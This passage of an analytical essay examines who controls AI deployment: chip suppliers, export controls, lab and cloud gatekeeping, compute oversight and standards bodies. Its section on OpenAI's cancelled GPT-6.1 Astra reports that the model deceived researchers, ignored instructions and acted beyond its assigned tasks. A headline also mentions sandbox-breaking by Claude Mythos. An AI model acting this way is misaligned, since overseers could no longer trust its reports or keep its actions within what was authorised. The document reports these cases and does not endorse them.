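The chain begins with lithography, the printing of circuit patterns on silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines used for the most advanced chips, and it meets Fishman's first two conditions more clearly than any other company in the chain. ASML does not deal with labs over model releases, but its machines affect which countries can produce a substitute for Nvidia's chips.

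TSMC received roughly 70 percent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in 2025, and its share of the most advanced chips is higher. It also does much of the advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory. Samsung and Intel have advanced factories too, but a designer that moves to one of them has to adapt its chip to a different manufacturing process. TSMC makes Nvidia's accelerators, and The Machine Behind AI, an unsigned website, also lists Google's TPU, Microsoft's Maia and a planned OpenAI chip as TSMC products. TSMC's position is thus much like that of the foundry in the table.

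Accelerators also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips close to the processor to supply it with data quickly. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) reports that SK hynix had 50 percent of second-quarter HBM revenue, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent (the total exceeds 100 because of rounding). The concentration index H fell from 0.42 in the first quarter, when SK hynix had 58 percent, to about 0.39 in the second.

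With three memory suppliers, no single one should be a chokepoint unless memory is scarce. IT之家's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元* (2026) reports that analysts at Counterpoint Research think buyers are now competing for supply instead of bargaining over price, and that major new factories will not start production until 2028. If Micron stopped supplying in such a tight market, its rivals would have little to spare and some buyers would go without, so even a supplier with 18 percent of the market can have considerable leverage.

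Fishman gives Nvidia more than 85 percent of the market for AI chips. Nvidia has a little over 60 percent of total computing capacity, probably because that measure includes chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google holds about 25 percent of all the AI computing capacity sold since 2022, and that TPUs, Google's own chips, provide about three-quarters of that share, which would be about 19 percent of the world total. The other large cloud companies rely mainly on Nvidia.

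### Nvidia's levers

When chips are scarce, Nvidia can decide who gets them first. Its most visible recent decision of this kind concerned China. The US government had been willing since January 2026 to license sales there of the H200, a chip from Nvidia's older Hopper generation, but on 17 November interim chief executive Colette Kress said that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the third quarter, and Kress did not explain the change.

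Nvidia's decision had less influence over whether China can run advanced AI than it appears to, because Beijing was already keeping most of the chips out. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter mainland China, while several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. By Dahl's test, Nvidia's decision affected only the chips that Beijing would have let in, and it is unclear how many that was. The effect on deployment is also slow, because a developer that gets fewer chips can keep offering its existing models, though it has less capacity to serve users and train its next model.

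In the United States, AI labs mostly get Nvidia's chips through cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that around half of Nvidia's revenue from flagship AI chips in 2023–2025 came from Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Marciniak observes in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) that a company with its own cloud and a profitable business can reserve scarce processors. Nvidia has bought shares in smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, which gives it more customers to choose from and makes it less dependent on those five companies.

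Memory makers allocate future supply by contract, including supply of the flash memory that data centres use for storage. UA.News' *Global NAND revenue rose 23% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that SK hynix has promised at least half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028 to 14 customers, and that Kioxia has allocated everything it can make in 2027. A cloud company without such a contract may have to wait, whatever it is willing to pay.

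Nvidia also gains influence from its software, because programmers who use its CUDA platform to write code for its chips have to adapt and retest that code before it runs well on another company's. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the Chinese lab DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on chips from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, and had gone back to Nvidia's chips for training. The case shows that a lack of good substitutes can change a release date, but because Nvidia did nothing to cause the delay, it is evidence more of dependence on Nvidia than of Nvidia's influence.

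Nvidia also invests in its customers. In September 2025 it announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages as OpenAI installed Nvidia systems. The plan was not binding, and in February 2026 Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion instead. It promised Anthropic up to $10 billion in November 2025, and a year later it joined the private placement alongside Anthropic's share sale. Such investments help labs buy more chips and serve more people. Anthropic did not give Nvidia exclusivity in return. Broadcom, Google and Amazon, which all offer alternatives to Nvidia's chips, account for almost 59 percent of the computing deals that Anthropic listed by value.

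On 3 September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, for $12.93 billion, and promised to leave the platform open. The owner of a hosting platform can see which models people download and can remove a model, so Nvidia would gain a little of both the panopticon and the chokepoint effect. Its power to exclude would probably be weak, because anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can upload them elsewhere. Knowing what developers use could be more useful, for example in deciding which models Nvidia's own software should support first. Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep its promise, since people who download free models need chips to run them.

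A supplier could also build checks into its chips. Nvidia has developed software that estimates where its chips are, but customers choose whether to install it, and smugglers would choose not to. A compulsory check would be more effective. If it could also switch chips off, whoever controlled it would have leverage over every customer for as long as the chips were in use. Nvidia has publicly rejected the idea of an off switch.

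### How a government borrows the supplier's position

The United States has no authority to tell a Chinese developer when to release a model, but it can limit what Nvidia sells, which can affect what the developer is able to train and run. An export control thus uses formal authority over a supplier to influence the supplier's customers.

Through detailed conditions on H200 export licences, the US government in effect took over part of Nvidia's allocation policy. According to Financial Express, a company could ship to China and Macau no more than 50 percent of the quantity it shipped to US customers for domestic use. Exports could not reduce the production capacity available to Americans, and the chips had to pass independent tests in the United States. The government also collected a 25 percent tariff on the chips as they passed through the country.

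Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could often rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there sold computing power to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, began restricting this practice on 19 November 2026. Its new rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

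The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

This agrees with the figure of about 750 in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The number is small for a company that trains frontier models.

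The rule may also give chip suppliers some of the panopticon effect they have lacked. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS expects exporters to obtain and keep records of the checks a foreign data centre makes on its customers, including who owns those customers. If the data centre will not provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before going ahead.

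It is less certain that the United States has the domestic institutions that Farrell and Newman's theory requires. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS previously advised companies that providing computing capacity was not subject to its rules, and urged Congress to pass a bill extending its powers. BIS now claims that existing rules have covered such services to China since 2023. If a court disagreed, the government would still have jurisdiction over Nvidia but would lose some of its control over the data centres.

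Some restricted chips also get past the controls. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes research that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models. The patterns suggest that the models' developers trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to export to China.

Suppliers also try to influence the controls. Jensen Huang argued for years that American companies should be able to sell to China, and Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) credits him and President Trump with brokering the H200 arrangement. Dahl's two conditions hold, because the policy changed after Huang lobbied for it and he had direct access to the president. However, Trump announced the change after meeting China's president, Xi Jinping, so diplomacy may also have been a cause. Nvidia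 also asked to sell the more advanced Blackwell chips to China, but the administration never agreed.

Huang's resignation can at most have affected the timing of the remote-access rule, which came out three days later. The rule is 132 pages long, so officials must have written most of it while he was still chief executive. BIS (2026) described the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, and WilmerHale takes this wording as a sign that government departments disagreed about issuing it. Fishman likewise describes one camp in the administration that wanted tighter controls and another that wanted China to depend on American chips. Part of the government already wanted what Nvidia wanted, so Nvidia did not have to persuade all of it.

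### Do chip suppliers govern deployment?

Most of a chip supplier's leverage ends when it sells the chip. A cloud provider can suspend a customer at short notice, but Nvidia cannot easily take back a processor it has sold. It keeps some control through software. For example, since 2017 the licence for the software that runs its GeForce gaming chips has barred most data-centre use, which pushes cloud companies towards its more expensive products. Customers also have reason to stay on good terms with Nvidia because they need its next generation of chips. Neither power lets Nvidia approve or block a particular AI model.

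Selling chips weakens Nvidia's own power over them much more than the power the government exercises through the company. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new rule covers changes of use after export, even if the chips' current holder had no part in the original sale. Data centres that already provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence.

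A supplier also usually gains by selling to as many customers as possible, which is consistent with Huang's campaign to sell to China and Nvidia's interest in open models. Scarcity weakens this incentive, because a supplier with a queue of buyers can refuse one and sell to another. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that the investment bank Jefferies expected the remote-access rule to reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. Kress replied that the rule would not affect total revenue because of the backlog of orders. If she is right, Nvidia could turn away those customers without losing revenue. But if supply caught up with demand, each refusal would mean a lost sale, and Nvidia would have more reason to resist new controls.

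Substitutes for Nvidia's chips are growing too. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) calls Google's TPU programme the most mature effort by a large cloud company to design its own AI chips, and Anthropic's contracts show that a leading lab will rely heavily on TPUs. This reduces Nvidia's leverage over Google and Anthropic. Nvidia keeps more of its leverage over a small lab whose code depends on CUDA and whose cloud provider has only Nvidia chips.

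As Fishman warns, using a chokepoint encourages substitutes because it gives other countries a reason to protect themselves. China restricts imports of the H200 partly to make its technology companies use domestic processors, even though it needs more computing power now. It also refines roughly 90 percent of the world's rare earths, and its commerce ministry has promised unspecified countermeasures to the November rule. But customers moving from Nvidia to Google's TPUs still buy chips that TSMC makes on ASML's machines.

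## How labs and cloud providers decide who may use a model

A chip supplier loses most of its control over a chip by selling it, but a lab can keep deciding who uses its model because most of its customers never receive the model itself. This is gatekeeping, or control over access through contract and technical permission. The contract sets out who may use the model and for what, and the technical permission is the account or setting needed to use it.

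### From release to revocation

In hosted deployment, a lab or cloud company runs the model on its own machines, and customers send it requests over the internet. For example, a bank's security team might want to use Google Cloud to access Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic calls its most capable model for cybersecurity.

Anthropic released the model in two versions in November 2026. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes the company as saying that Claude Fable and Claude Mythos "are the same underlying model". Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is for organisations that Anthropic has approved. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable uses classifiers, programs that screen requests, to block work such as penetration testing, in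 which testers attack a system with its owner's permission. An older model, Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests. In early testing Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1, though Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. A lab can therefore change what the public may do with a model by adjusting a classifier, without changing any contract.

Google also had to agree to offer the model. The bank then applies to Anthropic for one of three levels of access, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes:

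| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Testing power grids or interbank transfer systems | Organisations | 25 | None |

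For the identity check that follows, the bank gives its legal name, address and registration number, and runs a command in its Google account to prove that the applicant administers the account. An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for Specialized Access, so officials have a say in who gets the least restricted version.

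In every tier, Anthropic's usage policy still applies, and the programme forbids extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data, among other things. Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse. For the version of Claude it is using, the bank has to turn on a Google setting that shares the data with Anthropic.

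Amazon's equivalent service, Bedrock, does not yet support the human review of safety warnings that Anthropic requires by default. Only organisations that Anthropic has exempted from data retention can use the programme there. A bank without an exemption might therefore get Mythos through Google but not through Amazon, even though neither Amazon nor Anthropic objects to the bank.

Either company can end the bank's access. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw it in its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies, and Google can suspend the bank's cloud account under its own terms. The bank's administrators decide which employees get access. Selling through a cloud gives a second company control over access, but the lab usually keeps the most important decisions. When Mythos 5.2 reached GovCloud, Amazon's cloud region for sensitive government work, on 30 November, agencies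 still had to apply to Anthropic (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026).

The division of work differs even within one cloud. Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* lists both Anthropic-managed and Google-managed versions of Claude on Google Cloud, while Anthropic hosts the version that Microsoft sells. Where Anthropic runs the service itself, it presumably depends less on the cloud company's cooperation to detect misuse.

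### Bars by region and ownership

Labs also refuse customers because of where they are or who owns them. Anthropic already excluded customers in China and some other countries. In September 2025, it extended the exclusion to companies controlled by owners in those countries, wherever the companies operate, including any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. A software firm in Singapore would lose access if a Beijing company owned 60 percent of it, but might keep access if the stake were 40 percent, unless the Beijing company controlled the firm in some other way.

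Anthropic argued that the law in such countries could force these companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that the companies could use Claude to help build rival models. An executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The expected loss suggests that the bar was more than a gesture, though Anthropic also had a commercial interest in denying competitors its models.

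The remote-access rule that BIS issued fourteen months later also depends on a customer's parent company, but it concerns large amounts of computing power, while Anthropic's bar applies from the first request. The bar probably affects the excluded firms less than it sounds, because they can use another lab's model. By Dahl's test, Anthropic had more influence over which model they used than over whether they used AI.

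### Restricting Mythos and Astra

Anthropic's three tiers grew out of a much smaller scheme. In April 2026, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave Claude Mythos Preview to eleven named partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It did not plan to release the model generally, because it judged that such models could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. The named partners included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Broadcom and Nvidia, all of which supply Anthropic or own shares in it. Some of the companies with the most leverage over Anthropic were therefore among the first to get its most dangerous model, though this does not prove favouritism, because they also make software and hardware that much of the world relies on.

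In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. It also predicts that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need such capabilities, far too many to choose individually.

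OpenAI had started from that assumption. SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Signals a New Era in AI-Powered Cybersecurity* contrasts Glasswing with OpenAI's release of GPT-5.4-Cyber a week later to thousands of identity-verified defenders. Anthropic has since moved towards the same method. On 6 October it moved the Glasswing members into Specialized Access and opened its three tiers to applicants, so an independent bug hunter can now apply for a form of Mythos that was available only to chosen organisations six months earlier.

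After the change, Anthropic and governments still made decisions about access. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco kept the preview model after a US export order in June, while the EU's cybersecurity agency lost access. Labs also decide which outside testers see a model before its release. Anthropic reportedly left the UK's AI Security Institute out of the testing of Mythos 5.1 in September (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*), but the institute did test the model behind Mythos 5.2.

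OpenAI chose to restrict particular functions of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) places the model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the company's own safety framework. This means that, given suitable tools and access, the model can find new security holes in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to release Astra soon but limit its most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI regards sales for defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, so the company may lose a sale for each defender it excludes, but it could lose many more if a paying user carried out an attack.

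Since then OpenAI has made models at this level more widely available. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that both GPT-6.2 models, released in November, reached the Critical level, and that OpenAI sells them to ordinary paying subscribers with more monitoring and stricter filters. GPT-6.2 Sol, the everyday model, costs a quarter as much per unit of text as GPT-6.2 Astra. A Critical rating therefore does not prevent public release. The protection depends on how well the filters and monitoring work, and outsiders find that harder to check than whether a model is on sale.

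### The release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that, in internal tests, the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI's own explanation was milder. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company judged that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done.

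GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November. If it replaced the cancelled model, customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer for an improved Astra, depending on the planned October launch date. The delay was modest, but OpenAI gave up a planned launch without any public order from a regulator, while competing closely with Anthropic. It had also just had a summer of security incidents, and concern about how customers or governments would react may have influenced the decision alongside the test results.

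### OpenAI, SpaceX and Cursor

A lab can also cut off a business that resells its model. Cursor, a popular programming tool, lets developers choose among models from several labs. SpaceX, which trains its own Grok models, completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026. On 28 August OpenAI gave notice that it would end Cursor's access on 12 November and would not supply it with future models.

OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited time after a change of control. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms. It accused Twitter of breaking a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and noted that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service.

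Even after the cut-off, developers would still have been able to use supported OpenAI models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly and entering their own access keys, according to IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026). IDC also saw a competitive motive for the withdrawal, which would help Codex, OpenAI's own coding product.

OpenAI extended the product's access to its models on 12 November instead of cutting it off. It announced a new agreement on 2 December, two days after SpaceX had renamed the product Grok Build. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that the agreement covers the GPT-6.2 models and has stronger protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs. The reference to outputs suggests that OpenAI was worried about SpaceX training Grok on them.

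OpenAI seems to have used the threat of withdrawal to get better terms, but Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that neither the details of the protections nor the reasons for the reversal are public. It cites TechCrunch's suggestions that OpenAI wanted the revenue before going public and that SpaceX hoped to win OpenAI as a customer for its data centres. If the new protections are weak, SpaceX gave up little and OpenAI's threat had little influence. Both companies had something to lose, which, in Emerson's terms, made a settlement more likely than a break.

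### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Cloud providers can refuse customers for reasons of their own. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms forbid the mass surveillance of civilians. The company began a review on 15 August, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that it had disabled some services, including particular cloud storage and AI services, to a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

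Microsoft reviewed its own business records, such as accounts and emails, rather than the customer's files because of its privacy commitments. It found evidence for parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. An earlier review, published in May, had found no evidence that the ministry had broken its terms. Microsoft could therefore have enforced its policy earlier, but it needed journalists to identify what to investigate. Employees had also protested for months against the company's work for the Israeli military, and some had occupied Smith's office in August. The journalists' influence is easier to establish than the employees' because Smith credited the Guardian's reporting.

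Microsoft continued its other business with the Israeli military, including cybersecurity services. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data out of the Netherlands soon after the first article, and that intelligence sources believed it planned to use Amazon's cloud. If so, Microsoft changed where the surveillance system ran and perhaps interrupted it, but did not end it.

### Clouds as regulatory intermediaries

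Microsoft was enforcing its own rule, but a cloud provider can also apply a government's rules, which would make it a regulatory intermediary. In the standard model, which Kenneth Abbott, David Levi-Faur and David Snidal set out in 2017, a regulator makes a rule to change a target's conduct, and an intermediary helps to apply it. For example, governments require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments, because banks see transactions that officials do not. The arrangement works badly if the intermediary shares interests with the target.

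Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, apply the model to AI. They argue that companies providing large amounts of computing power should have legal obligations in four roles. Cloud companies already do some of this work, mostly for their own reasons:

| Role | What clouds already do | What Heim and colleagues want required |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect data centres and customers' data | Security standards that help prevent the theft of models |
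| Record keeper | Track use for billing | Records of who uses computing power at frontier scale, at home and abroad |
| Verifier | Check accounts and payment | Checks on customers' identity and on whether large AI projects match what developers have reported |
| Enforcer | Suspend customers who break their terms | Refusal of computing power to developers or models that break the law |

The difference between a cloud provider's own terms and a legal duty matters most when enforcing a rule would mean losing a valuable customer. A provider can make an exception to its own terms, but a legal duty would apply to every large provider, so a customer could not escape it just by switching to a rival.

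Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, work out the record-keeping part. Their scheme would cover customers above a threshold for the total number of operations, which a cloud can estimate from the chip-hours on a bill. Take the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and assume a chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second that runs at 40 percent of that speed on average:

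10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours

This is about 32,000 chips running for 90 days, which no cloud company could overlook. But if a customer split the work equally between two providers, each would see only half of it. Egan and Heim therefore want providers to cooperate. Anthropic already spreads its work across many suppliers for ordinary commercial reasons, so split workloads would be a problem even if nobody tried to evade the rule.

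Cloud providers also cannot see everything a regulator might want to know. Heim and colleagues think that providers can probably tell whether a large job is training a model or running one. Without access to the customer's code and data, however, they think providers cannot verify which data went into training or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. Monitoring individual users is even harder. Ansari (2026) observes in *Beyond Training* that training involves a few large, identifiable customers, while using a finished model involves huge numbers of small requests, many of them from software.

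The United States began to build such a scheme in 2023 with Executive Order 14110, which called for cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. The order is no longer in force. The BIS remote-access rule revives part of the idea through its checks on the customers of foreign data centres. It does not cover American developers who train models at home, whom Heim and colleagues also wanted to include.

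The proposal's biggest weakness is probably that the intermediaries are not independent of the labs. The largest cloud providers own stakes in the leading labs, so a regulator that told them to cut off a developer could be asking them to damage their own investments. Heim and colleagues acknowledge these close links and want the duties to cover computing power that a company uses itself, but that would not remove the providers' reason to be lenient.

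### Who should have the last word on use?

The Microsoft case also raises the question of whether a supplier should overrule an organisation that uses its technology. Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over this in 2026. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) compares two answers. One gives special authority to the developer, because it knows the model's abilities best and may see a danger before anyone else. The other gives the deploying organisation the final decision over each important action, because it knows the circumstances and has to answer for the result.

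Wang objects to the first view because a developer can have "authority without consequence". It may understand the model very well but not know a hospital's legal duties or a bank's contracts. Wang concludes that developers should be able to restrict dangerous capabilities, but that deploying organisations should usually decide whether a particular action goes ahead. The guidance Wang reviews from the US standards agency NIST, Singapore, Japan and Canada is mostly consistent with this, while the EU puts more responsibility on developers.

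The criteria favour that answer somewhat, since only one of Wang's six, the ability to see frontier risks early, clearly supports the developer. Wang also assumes that the deploying organisation bears the consequences of its actions, which is often true of a bank that corrupts its own records. It was not true of Unit 8200, because the Palestinians whose calls it recorded bore the consequences of its surveillance. Where most of the harm falls on outsiders, the deploying organisation has a weaker claim to make the final decision, although this does not mean the supplier should make it instead.

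Anthropic's tiers already divide authority roughly as Wang recommends. Anthropic decides whether a bank's in-house testers may use Mythos to write an exploit. The testers must also confirm that someone with authority over the target system has approved each test in advance, so the bank decides whether and when to attack its own payment system.

### Models that nobody can recall

All of these controls depend on the customer not having the model's weights. Once a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can run or retrain a copy, and the developer cannot revoke it. Ansari reviewed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict models in use and found commercial technology for fifteen. However, Ansari concluded that retraining removes the safeguards inside a model, and that none of the twenty was adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. These are largely one researcher's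 judgements. A second rater scored seven of the twenty for readiness, agreed on five and rated the other two more cautiously.

After a lab releases a model's weights, controls outside the model can still limit who uses it. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so many users rent it from cloud providers, which can refuse them and so take over the lab's role as gatekeeper.

Restricting a closed model achieves less the sooner an open one catches up. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. If that had held for hacking skills in 2026, an open model would have matched Mythos Preview by early July, five weeks after Anthropic announced its second group of Glasswing partners. But an average across general tests may be a poor guide to one skill. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have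 comparable models within 6 to 12 months and warned that they might release them without safeguards.

In late November an executive at Booz Allen, a government contractor, still described finding vulnerabilities as a clear American advantage. Because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, this suggests that open-weight models lag by more than three months in this skill. However, Booz Allen is hardly neutral, since it took part in Anthropic's programme and sells cybersecurity services.

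Defenders also have to use the time that early access gives them. Some of the organisations with early access reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic now considers checking, disclosing and patching these flaws the bottleneck. Once a comparable open model appears, any flaws that remain unpatched will be available to attackers no lab has vetted.

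## How standards bodies and outside evaluators set rules

Labs decide who can use their models, but outside groups write some of the rules and run some of the tests that labs rely on. These groups include committees of engineers, industry associations and small nonprofits, none of which can fine a developer or order a model off the market.

### Standards and private authority

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define a standard as "a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use, to bring the best degree of order to a given context. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, by Roberts and Ziosi, adopts this definition and contrasts it with a wider one from Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli (2011). They count as a standard any rule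 an expert body uses to prescribe, in law or in practice, the quality or performance of a practice, procedure or product. If every large lab copied a testing method from a nonprofit, the method would meet Büthe and Mattli's definition but not ISO's. The wider definition suits a study of influence better, because developers often follow texts that no recognised body has approved.

Private organisations that set rules hold private authority when others accept that they should follow those rules. Jessica Green's *Rethinking Private Authority* (2014) describes two sources of this authority. States grant delegated authority and can take it back, as with the private firms that verified emission cuts under the Kyoto Protocol. Private rule-makers gain entrepreneurial authority by getting others to follow their rules. Green's example is the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a method for counting emissions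 that two private organisations wrote and companies then chose to use. A standard can also start as voluntary and gain a state's backing later.

### How a voluntary text comes to bind

Suppose a voluntary standard for suppliers of AI software calls for testing the software before every major update and keeping the results. A company whose software uses a frontier lab's model to rank job applicants can at first ignore the standard without consequence.

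Roberts and Ziosi describe how a voluntary standard can become a legal obligation when a legislature cites it, but some citations are much weaker. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry best practices into their safety frameworks, which leaves them free to choose which ones to use. A Texas law in force since January 2026 gives a company a defence if it finds its own violation through internal review and substantially follows guidance from NIST or a comparable framework.

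Buyers can require suppliers to meet a standard even when no law does. A ministry can demand certification from every bidder, and a bank can write the same condition into its contracts. If enough large customers do so, the supplier will probably follow the standard for all its customers, since one set of procedures is cheaper than two. Roberts and Ziosi expect this pressure to be weaker in AI than in retail supply chains, because a general-purpose model has customers in so many industries that no single buyer dominates.

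An insurer can refuse to cover a company that ignores a standard, or charge it more. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own standard.

If someone harmed by the software sues, the standard can also serve as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, of what a careful company would have done. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, even though most owners did not supply radios. A lab that did only what its rivals do could also be held liable.

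### One requirement's route through the EU system

The EU has the most formal version of this process. Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to have a quality management system. That means written procedures for testing, data handling, risk management and incident reporting, among other things. The requirement became a usable standard in these steps:

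1. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write standards in ten areas, including quality management.
2. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafted a text with experts sent by national standards bodies.
3. The national bodies put the draft out for public comment from October 2025.
4. The Commission cited the finished standard, EN 18286:2026, in the EU's Official Journal. It announced this on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).
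5. Providers that follow the standard now benefit from a presumption that they conform with Article 17, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains.

A provider can ignore EN 18286, but it then has to show with its own evidence that its procedures comply with the law. If it follows the standard, an authority that thinks its procedures fall short of the law has to prove it. Following the standard is far cheaper for small companies, so most of them will probably do so.

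A harmonised standard helps determine how providers comply with the rules for high-risk AI systems, but not which providers have to comply. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that some companies had hoped to take a product out of the high-risk category by applying harmonised standards and checking the product themselves. The Commission's draft guidelines rule this out.

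The effect on frontier models is indirect, because the high-risk rules apply to particular uses. A recruitment company that must document its tests will want information from the lab whose model it uses, and may switch to another lab if it cannot get any.

### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members of JTC 21 in January 2025 and found that 55 percent represented companies or consultancies and 9 percent represented civil society. These figures overstate what the company experts can do alone, since national standards bodies cast the formal votes, but the experts do write the drafts. Few better figures exist. Roberts and Ziosi found very little public data on who proposes and drafts standards, which is partly why they interviewed 50 people involved in making or using them.

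The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has taken up the secrecy of AI standard-setting. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* mentions an inquiry into how the Commission ensures transparency and accountability in this process. The Ombudsman then published *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) on 27 November. The Ombudsman has no regulatory power and can only make recommendations, but is trying to influence the standards bodies, which also lack regulatory power, through the Commission.

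More openness would not make participation equal. *Shared responsibility, unequal power* (2026) concludes that EU arrangements for involving many stakeholders often disregard differences in resources, and so favour industry and technical experts over public-interest groups. For example, a charity may have the right to comment on a draft but have no staff free to attend two years of meetings.

### Did late standards move a legal date?

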